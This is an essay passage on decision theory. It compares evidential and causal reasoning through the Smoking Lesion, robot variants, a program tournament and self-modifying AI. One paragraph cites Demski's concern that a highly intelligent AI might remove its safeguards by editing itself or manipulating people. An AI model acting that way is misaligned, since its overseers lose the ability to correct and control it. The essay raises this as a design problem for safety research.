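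### Whose statistics apply to you?

*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* uses an example that doesn't rely on a craving, in which a farmer wants rain. Critics suppose that an EDT farmer would turn on the sprinklers to get it, because sprinklers make the lawn wet and rain is more likely on days when the lawn is wet. But the farmer should condition on turning on the sprinklers, not merely on a wet lawn, and experience shows that rain is no more likely after someone turns them on.

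According to the post, abstaining works the same way. Not smoking is good news if the reason is that you dislike tobacco, but neutral news if the reason is that you fear cancer, since people who enjoy smoking but give it up get cancer as often as those who carry on. A critic in *On the Smoking Lesion, P(Cancer|Smoking) != P(Cancer), by hypothesis* objected that these are not two acts, because the only options are to smoke or not to smoke, and the story stipulates that smoking is correlated with cancer. The reply was that you can observe your preferences and take them into account. That seems to be enough, since EDT doesn't need to count the reason as part of the act if the agent can condition on it separately.

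Another commenter raised a vaccine case as an objection to EDT. The vaccine lowers the risk of infection for both a high-risk minority and everyone else, but the minority gets vaccinated much more often, so vaccinated people are infected more often overall. The commenter's original figures were inconsistent, but in a corrected version, 27% of vaccinated people and 15% of unvaccinated people are infected. Should a parent who follows EDT refuse the vaccine for a child who may or may not belong to the minority?

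A parent who reasons evidentially need not refuse the vaccine if they know why the overall figures look as they do. High-risk people seek out the vaccine for themselves, but this parent is deciding without knowing the child's risk. If the child has the population's 20% chance of belonging to the minority, the risk is 13.2% with the vaccine and 16.8% without it, so the parent should have the child vaccinated.

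The correction is right, but it relies on an explanation of where the correlation came from. A commenter who favoured formal causal methods gave the example of a doctor who gives a drug mainly to the sickest patients. Treated patients then die more often than untreated ones, even if the drug helps. A defender answered that an EDT doctor would condition on each patient's vital signs as well as on the drug. That works when the records contain whatever guided earlier prescriptions. If earlier doctors also used information they didn't record, the records don't directly show how patients would fare under a doctor who ignores it. EDT specifies which probability to use, but estimating it from other people's choices may require most of the causal analysis that EDT was supposed to avoid.

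We shouldn't dismiss the statistics just because the people in them weren't using EDT. By that argument, an EDT agent could ignore every accident that happened to someone who reasoned differently, including falls from cliffs.

### Robots that don't know what they like

The LessWrong post *Is EDT correct?* asks whether EDT ever chooses wrongly if the tickle defence is allowed. It tries a counterexample in which a law of physics affects both your decision to chew gum and the number of planets, but says this seems to fail for the same reason as the lesion. On the Alignment Forum, Benya Fallenstein described a long-standing unease about using the Smoking Lesion against EDT, because an AI would know its own utility function and so would already know whether it valued "smoking".

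The AI researcher Abram Demski removed that knowledge. His post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (a steelman is the strongest version of an argument) first objects that the original problem is ill-posed. People with the lesion are supposed to smoke more often, but if everyone follows EDT and EDT recommends abstaining, nobody smokes and there is no correlation. Demski's version therefore has to produce the correlation among EDT agents.

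Half of the robots are smoke-lovers, which value smoking at +10. The other half value it at −1, because cigarettes cost something. All the robots value being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether it smokes or not. Each robot uses its own utility function to calculate what its options are worth, but the part of it that holds beliefs can't access that function or observe the calculation. A smoke-lover therefore doesn't know that it is one and has no tickle to notice. The robots also act at random on rare occasions, so there are always a few smokers to learn from.

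EDT smoke-lovers smoke just often enough that smoking and abstaining look equally good to them. If they smoked only at random, smoking would reveal nothing and they would all choose to smoke, but if they all smoked, smoking would mean certain destruction and they would all abstain. The two options look equally good when smoking raises a robot's probability of being a smoke-lover by 10 points, here from 50% to 60%, which requires smoke-lovers to smoke about one and a half times as often as the other robots. If the random rate is 1%, they smoke about 1.5% of the time. Almost all of them give up 10 units of pleasure, and the hunter still destroys them. A CDT smoke-lover smokes, because it expects −40 from smoking and −50 from abstaining.

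This is a much better case against EDT than the original. Demski admits that the robots are badly designed and that the lesson may be to build agents that know what they want. But he also suggests why CDT might be useful. If an agent could condition on everything that goes into its decision, EDT and CDT would agree. When it can't, CDT cuts the links that the missing knowledge would have screened off.

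In the comments, Johannes Treutlein gave a variant in which the same ignorance makes CDT do worse than EDT. The robots don't mind being destroyed, but smoking later makes smoke-lovers terribly ill. A smoke-lover gets +10 from smoking if the hunter then destroys it and −90 if it survives. Abstaining is worth 0, and the other robots value smoking at −100 either way. A CDT smoke-lover gives itself a 50% chance of being destroyed, expects −40 from smoking, and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it will certainly be destroyed before it falls ill. It therefore smokes and gets +10.

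One reader thought CDT was right even here, and retold the story with a magic sword that helps good people and torments evil ones. The reader argued that if half of society is evil and you don't know which you are, you should leave the sword alone. Demski thought Treutlein's example was excellent and looked for a rule that would handle both cases. Under the rule Demski proposed, you first update on an act, then compare it with the alternative while holding fixed what you just learned about yourself. Treutlein showed that in his variant this rule scores abstaining higher than smoking whenever abstaining would leave the robot less than 80% sure that it was a smoke-lover. Demski conceded that the rule achieved less than he had thought.

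Treutlein also questioned whether EDT was at fault. Demski's smoke-lover allows that it might not be a smoke-lover, but even for that case it counts the enjoyment a smoke-lover would get. A consistent robot would use each type's utility function for the case in which it belongs to that type. In Demski's original story, both types would then make the same calculation, so smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type. Each would expect −45.5 from smoking and −50 from abstaining. All the robots would therefore smoke, including the half for whom smoking is only an expense.

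## What does the problem imply for how an AI should choose?

Some of the people who argued about these puzzles on LessWrong hoped to build an AI. In *Decision Theories*, orthonormal reports that they see the advanced theories as a natural basis for one. Orthonormal also hopes these theories will repair the bad reputation that CDT's choices give rationality, and perhaps explain some of our moral rules.

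One argument for building on advanced decision theories is that an AI able to rewrite its own code might adopt one regardless of which theory its programmers gave it. Even a CDT agent accepts that its present acts, including rewriting itself, can affect what others do later. If it expects to face situations in which an advanced theory would do better, it will switch.

### What would a self-modifying agent turn into?

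Orthonormal cautions that a CDT agent that rewrites itself will then care only about decisions that other agents make after the rewrite. Suppose the agent rewrites itself at noon. If Omega will scan its code at one o'clock and fill the boxes accordingly, becoming a one-boxer causes the million to be there, so the agent becomes a one-boxer for that case. If Omega scanned the code at eleven, nothing the agent does at noon can affect the prediction, so the new agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A TDT agent would take one box in both cases.

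In the comments on *Decision Theories*, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the right criterion is whether the other agent's decision depends causally on the rewriting, which isn't quite the same as whether it comes afterward. If Omega scans the code at eleven, before the rewriting, but doesn't fill the boxes until one, its decision comes after the change but doesn't depend on it. Orthonormal agreed, having sacrificed some accuracy to make the explanation easier for novices, but admitted when Nesov pressed the point that "we don't really understand it yet".

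So a CDT agent has a reason to abandon CDT, but not to adopt TDT in full. The Smoking Lesion gives it no reason to abandon CDT, since it already smokes. It would want to change itself to abstain only in something like the surgeon's version, and only if it could do so before the surgeon made the forecast.

It's less clear what an EDT agent would do. Suppose it can rewrite itself to be a smoker now, long before anyone offers it a cigarette. If it counts its future self among the smokers in the statistics, it expects −63 if it changes and −17 if it doesn't, so it doesn't change. But most of those people smoked because of the lesion, whereas this agent would smoke because of its new code. If it thinks that whether it rewrites itself is no evidence about the lesion, its chance of having the lesion is 50% either way. It then expects −35 as a smoker and −45 as an abstainer, so it makes the change.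 The self-modification argument therefore has the same reference class problem as the original choice.

An AI also has designers, who can decide how it will choose before it runs. A commenter, Irgy, argued that CDT does fine in Newcomb's Problem if the agent can commit itself before the prediction. When Nesov asked about a prediction made before the agent existed, Irgy answered that whatever process creates the agent is then a "meta-agent", and that the alien is predicting that process. Nesov saw no need for a meta-agent, since humans evolved from things that weren't agents, and an agent following something like TDT would get the million without ever having had a chance to commit itself. Irgy's account does fit an AI that people design, and Yudkowsky's precommitment test then applies to the designers. Even if they follow CDT, they should build an AI that one-boxes if a predictor will examine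 its finished code, but they should not build one that abstains from smoking in the Smoking Lesion.

Self-modification also threatens any safeguards the designers put in. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski argues that designers must make sure a highly intelligent AI not only starts out safe but also has no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by editing itself or by manipulating people. Demski calls the persistence of an agent's properties "tiling" and sketches some basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory. A CDT agent that expects to meet good predictors is an awkward starting point for such work because it would edit its own decision theory.

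### Should designers build causality in?

CDT requires an agent to know what causes what, and the Smoking Lesion seems to show that an agent needs this knowledge. The commenter Dmytry drew a different lesson, writing that CDT "looks like a hack" because people took a while to work out from observation that their world runs on causes, then hard-coded that conclusion into an agent. Some of the advanced theories seemed to Dmytry to repeat the mistake. Dmytry thought an agent that couldn't learn about causes from evidence would be crippled in many other ways, and doubted that it could even work out Newtonian physics.

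The question came up again in a separate thread, where a reader asked where the probabilities in these theories should come from. Orthonormal answered that many people on LessWrong saw Judea Pearl's work as the right way to formalize causality, but that if it were simple to get from sensory information to the right causal model, "we'd probably have AGI already" (artificial general intelligence, a machine able to reason about more or less anything). Dmytry replied that such a machine should work out causality for itself, arguing that people don't seem to be born with the notion and that even Dmytry's cats had apparently picked some of it up.

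"You have to start somewhere, though," orthonormal wrote, and then argued that people grasp causes much as they see, using evolved heuristics that work well but that nobody understands well enough to program. Orthonormal pointed out that the visual cortex has a special structure before the eyes open. Dmytry argued that evolution had had too few generations to hard-wire anything so complicated in mammals, and that other parts of the brain can take over after early damage. Orthonormal eventually withdrew from the discussion.

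How much causal reasoning humans inherit doesn't settle what a designer should do. "Building causality in" could mean giving the agent a finished diagram, with an arrow from the lesion to cancer and none from smoking, and Dmytry is surely right that an agent should learn such things. It could also mean giving the agent a rule for using whatever diagram it has learned, such as CDT's rule of cutting the arrows that point to its own act. An agent could learn the whole diagram correctly without applying such a rule.

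Another commenter, ksvanhorn, suggested a way to do without a special rule. You can turn one of Pearl's causal diagrams into an ordinary diagram of probabilities by adding variables that represent interventions. In the worked example, the added variable would record whether people smoked of their own accord or because an experimenter tossed a coin and told them to. The lesion is present in 90% of those who smoke of their own accord, but only 50% of those who smoke because of the coin. Both figures are ordinary conditional probabilities that an agent could learn from data. Ksvanhorn thought that the difference between EDT and CDT disappears if you model your information correctly.

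The problem doesn't quite go away, because the agent must still decide which value of the new variable describes its own choice. Its deliberation isn't a coin toss, but it may also differ from whatever made other people smoke. A CDT agent always treats its choice like a coin toss, while a naive EDT agent treats it like everyone else's smoking. An EDT agent that uses the tickle defence looks for something it knows about itself that makes the question irrelevant.

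Will_Newsome wrote that academics' CDT is a theory with the wrong causal diagram, and that nobody expects a real AI built on "CDT" to be so dumb. Wedrifid objected that an agent that takes one box either isn't following CDT or isn't facing Newcomb's Problem. They were partly arguing about what the label "CDT" covers, but a programmer who wants to use CDT would need to know which causal diagram it uses.

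### A tournament of programs

Orthonormal called a decision theory an algorithm, but the commenter jsteinhardt objected that most decision theories don't specify how to do the computation. Taken literally, the rule "choose the best chess move" requires a search through every possible continuation of the game. Orthonormal's follow-up sequence, *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis*, which began on 24 March 2012, partly addresses this objection by presenting several theories as nearly explicit computer programs.

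The programs play one another in a tournament. In each game, two programs choose their outputs separately, and the game's code uses only those outputs to calculate what each programmer wins. Each program can read its opponent's source code and the game's code, but it has no memory of earlier rounds and can't modify itself. Orthonormal chose this artificial setting to avoid unrelated difficulties, such as whether an agent can trust its own senses.

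The obvious program to enter goes through its possible outputs, assumes each in turn, tries to prove what it would win, and picks the best. Orthonormal calls this "naive decision theory" and shows that it can fail in a game with only one player. Say that the program wins $1 for the output a and $10 for the output b. It might reason as follows:

1. It proves that it outputs a.
2. It proves that if it outputs a, it wins $1.
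3. It proves that if it outputs b, it wins $0.
4. It compares $1 with $0 and outputs a.

Step 3 is logically valid, though it looks absurd. In standard logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, and the program does not output b. Step 1 is also correct, because the program does output a as a result of this reasoning. Orthonormal calls statements like step 3 spurious counterfactuals. If the program had looked for proofs in a different order, it might have proved that b wins $10 and chosen b. The discussion of the second post includes a comparison with a calculator whose task is to report whatever it will report as the sum of 2 and 3. For that calculator, 42 is as consistent an answer as 5.

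Banning proofs about the program's own output wouldn't prevent spurious proofs, because the program could prove an equivalent statement without detecting the equivalence. The program also isn't guaranteed to find the sensible proofs first. LessWrong users showed that a maliciously written proof-searcher or game can lead it to the spurious ones.

In both naive decision theory and EDT, you suppose that you perform an act and work out what follows. EDT has a similar difficulty with acts that the agent is certain it won't perform. The probability of x given b is the probability of x and b together divided by the probability of b, so if b has no chance of happening, you divide by zero. Perhaps orthonormal had something like this in mind when complaining in the primer that EDT is hard to formalize. But the first three posts contain no program for EDT, so they don't show that the complaint is justified.

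### How the causal and timeless programs avoid the trap

In the second post, orthonormal's CDT program avoids spurious counterfactuals by substituting each possible pair of outputs into the game's code and calculating the payoff, without assuming that either program will produce those outputs. It then tries to deduce its opponent's output and chooses the best reply. If it can't, it plays its part in a Nash equilibrium. In the game with $1 and $10 it outputs b, but it defects against an exact copy of itself.

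One could patch it with an instruction to cooperate with identical programs. Orthonormal rejects this as ad hoc, and the patch would also miss the chance to cooperate with other programs that are nearly as cooperative.

The TDT program in the third post compares several simple strategies. Some always give the same output, while others depend on what the opponent will do, for example by matching its choice to cooperate or defect. The program calculates how well each strategy would do against its present opponent and picks the most successful. Before copying that strategy's output, it checks that it would do at least as well itself.

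In a one-player game, the opponent's output doesn't depend on the program's code. Whatever a strategy outputs against this fixed opponent, a constant strategy that always gives that output wins just as much. So some constant strategy is among the best, and the TDT program gets the right answer by copying it. If "always a" wins $1 and "always b" wins $10, the TDT program outputs b. It doesn't have to assume anything about its own output, because the prizes for constant strategies are facts about other, simpler programs.

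Orthonormal was prouder of another result, that two copies of the TDT program cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each has to check that the other will cooperate, which seems circular. The argument avoids the circularity by using Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can prove S. The post now opens with a warning that its main result is flawed as written. Orthonormal at first thought the flaw fatal but later found a fix. A footnote discusses one gap, that the program may not find a proof even if one exists. The argument about one-player games doesn't need Löb's theorem, because a fixed opponent doesn't try to prove anything about the program.

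### Where would the lesion go?

The Smoking Lesion is a one-player game, but it doesn't fit this tournament. You could represent the lesion as an opponent program that outputs "lesion" or "no lesion" at random. Smoking then scores 10 more than abstaining against either output, and both the CDT program and the TDT program smoke. But this version leaves out the correlation between smoking and the lesion that creates the puzzle.

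If the opponent could read the program's code and output "lesion" when it expected smoking, the correlation would return, but the opponent would be the forecasting surgeon again and the game would be Newcomb's Problem. To model the real Smoking Lesion, the lesion would have to influence which program enters the tournament, for instance by making some programmers write programs that smoke. But the payoffs depend only on the outputs, so the game can't also give those programmers cancer. The sequence therefore shows that the TDT program handles games in which nothing depends on its code, but it doesn't show how an agent could tell that the Smoking Lesion is such a game.

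A commenter on the third post raised the related objection that the TDT program can't start until someone has divided the world into the agent, other agents and "dumb matter", and the world doesn't divide so cleanly. The commenter thought anyone who takes this approach should at least admit that recognizing yourself and other agents is a problem, and say how one might solve it in principle. A later reader noticed that nobody had replied.

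An agent that is part of its environment has to reason about itself as one more physical system, whose parts can change and can work against each other. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of what makes it hard to formalize good reasoning for such agents, lists this among the obstacles. The lesion is a good example because it is inside the agent but does no reasoning. A tournament program doesn't have to reason about itself this way, since it consists only of its code.

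### Learning from other people's choices

A system that learns from records of human behaviour can make the naive EDT agent's mistake even if nobody programmed a decision theory into it. If it is trained on records of the 1,000 people in the worked example that don't show who has the lesion, it will correctly predict far more cancer among smokers than among abstainers. If it then chooses whichever act it predicts will turn out better, it will abstain. More records of the same kind won't help, because its predictions are already accurate for the people in those records.

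Records of people who tossed a coin to decide whether to smoke would help, because the smokers and the abstainers would get cancer about equally often. A system that learns from these records, and treats its own choices like the coin tosses, will smoke. But as with ksvanhorn's extra variable, its design or training has to make it treat its choices that way.

The same mistake can arise when a system imitates people who have information it lacks. Suppose half of a group of patients have an infection, and their doctors see a test result for it before prescribing. The doctors give antibiotics to 90% of the infected patients and 10% of the others, and their records mention the antibiotics but not the test. A system that learns to continue these records will prescribe antibiotics about half the time. A patient prescribed antibiotics by a doctor has a 90% chance of being infected, but if the system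 writes the prescription without having seen the test, the chance is still 50%. If the system treats its own prescription as the same evidence as a doctor's, it will continue as though the chance were 90%, and so might not order the test.

You could check for this fault by making the system prescribe by coin toss and seeing whether its estimated probability of infection goes up. Asking it what to do in the Smoking Lesion wouldn't reveal the fault, because a language model trained on the philosophical literature may explain correctly why you should smoke and still treat its own prescriptions as test results.
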